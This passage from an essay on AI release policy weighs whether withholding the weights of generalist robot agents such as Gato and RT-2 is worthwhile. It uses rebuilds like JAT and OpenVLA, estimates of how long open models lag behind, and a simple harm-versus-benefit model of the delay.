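Past progress among open models gives a rough estimate of how long they would take to match AMP1. π0, whose weights came out in February 2025, scores 5.0% on RoboLab-120. Praxis-1 came out 21 months later and scores 41 points higher. At that pace, open models would match AMP1 in about 20 more months, though they could do so much sooner if AMP1's approach also works with an open language model.

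These tests cover only developers who choose to enter. Neither Gemini Robotics nor GEN-1.5 is on NVIDIA's leaderboard, so it doesn't show how far open models are behind them. Entrants can also make the rankings less reliable. In RoboArena, some teams volunteered to test other policies but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, and the organisers now mark policies with few results.

### What a rebuild can confirm

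JAT is good evidence that Gato's method works, because its team used different expert agents, different data and its own code. Rerunning DeepMind's code on DeepMind's data would have been a weaker test, since any hidden peculiarity of the original setup would have remained.

However, a rebuild can't verify the original's scores. JAT scored 24 points below Gato's 87.0% on Meta-World, but the gap could come from JAT's smaller network, its experts or the missing prompts, so it is no reason to doubt Gato's score.

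A rebuild may not have the original's faults either. RT-2-X froze because of a flaw in its data that OpenVLA's developers had removed, so someone testing only OpenVLA would probably never have discovered the problem. *VLATest* (2024), an independent study of robot policies' weaknesses, described RT-2 as the state of the art but left it out because the model wasn't public. The study tested RT-1, RT-1-X, Octo and OpenVLA instead, so its findings may not apply to RT-2.

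Gallouédec and colleagues repeated the warning in Gato's paper that an agent might carry aggressive behaviour from a game into the real world, and added that they knew of no work demonstrating such transfer. Their agent, JAT, never controlled a physical robot, so it couldn't be used to test for this. Even if a rebuilt agent controlled a robot arm safely, Gato could still be dangerous, because the two would have learned from different recordings.

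Outsiders can learn things from a rebuild that aren't in the original paper. JAT's experiment with observation prediction is one example. *OpenWAM* (2026) describes an open world-action model built from separate modules because existing systems tie their parts together so closely that it is hard to tell which design choices matter.

### Estimating the delay

The only two delays measured here, eight months and 21 months, come from agents that somebody rebuilt. Including withheld agents that nobody has rebuilt would make the typical delay longer. But neither team was necessarily in a hurry, and a determined company could have been much faster. JAT's training run took nine days, so most of the 21 months probably passed before anyone had the interest, staff and data to start.

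A developer can better estimate how hard an agent would be to rebuild by asking which ingredient would be hardest for others to get. For OpenVLA, the robot recordings and the parts of the base model were already public, and the computing cost about $43,000. Data can be a much greater obstacle. Dyna Robotics trained its closed model, Dyna-2, on a million hours of first-person video filmed by people. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the score on a set of 14 tasks rose from 45% with 100,000 hours of video to 53% with a million. Success on one task, turning a key in a lockbox, rose from 0% to 90%.

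A group with a tenth of the data might therefore match most of Dyna-2's average performance and still lack a particular skill. If 1,000 people each filmed for six hours a day, they would need 167 working days, or about eight months, to collect a million hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, this would cost $20 million. The developer should estimate the delay separately for each skill it is worried about, since a rebuilt agent may gain the harmless skills first.

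### Is withholding pointless?

Some evidence suggests that withholding an agent only delays access to it. A small team rebuilt a version of Gato for a few thousand dollars of computing, and one public rebuild ends the delay for everyone. Withholding also limits what others can do with an agent. After OpenVLA's release, anyone could adapt it to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre chip, for perhaps $30, and a compressed version needs only 7 gigabytes of memory. Researchers couldn't retrain the withheld RT-2-X to fix its freezing, or test RT-2 independently. Robot makers also lose out when models are withheld. NVIDIA argues that open models are crucial in robotics because every deployment requires specialisation. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this, but OpenVLA's developers also had to fine-tune their model for each new setup.

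The case for delay is that a late or partial rebuild still leaves time to prepare. Neither JAT nor OpenVLA reproduced everything in its original, and people who would misuse an agent usually can't rebuild it themselves, so they have to wait for someone else to publish a rebuilt version.

Withholding an agent's weights delays both the harm and the benefit of release until someone rebuilds it. If open weights would cause harm h and bring benefit b each month, a delay of T months prevents h × T of harm and forgoes b × T of benefit. If h is smaller than b, a longer delay only increases the net loss. If h is larger, withholding helps, but the harm still begins once a rebuild appears. The delay has lasting value only if someone uses it to reduce h, for example by developing a fine-tuning kit that preserves a robot's cautious behavior. A kit that takes three months to develop would be ready before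 a rebuild that takes eight.

DeepMind's decision to withhold Gato's weights seems to have given the field time that it hardly used. Reed and colleagues had called for more research on tools against harm, but when JAT appeared 21 months later, Gallouédec and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied in depth how to apply the alignment methods developed for language models to generalist agents. The lost time probably mattered little, because Gato itself could do little harm. A developer that withholds the weights of a more dangerous agent should also fund research on preventing harm and let outside researchers test the agent, because it can't control when others will rebuild it.
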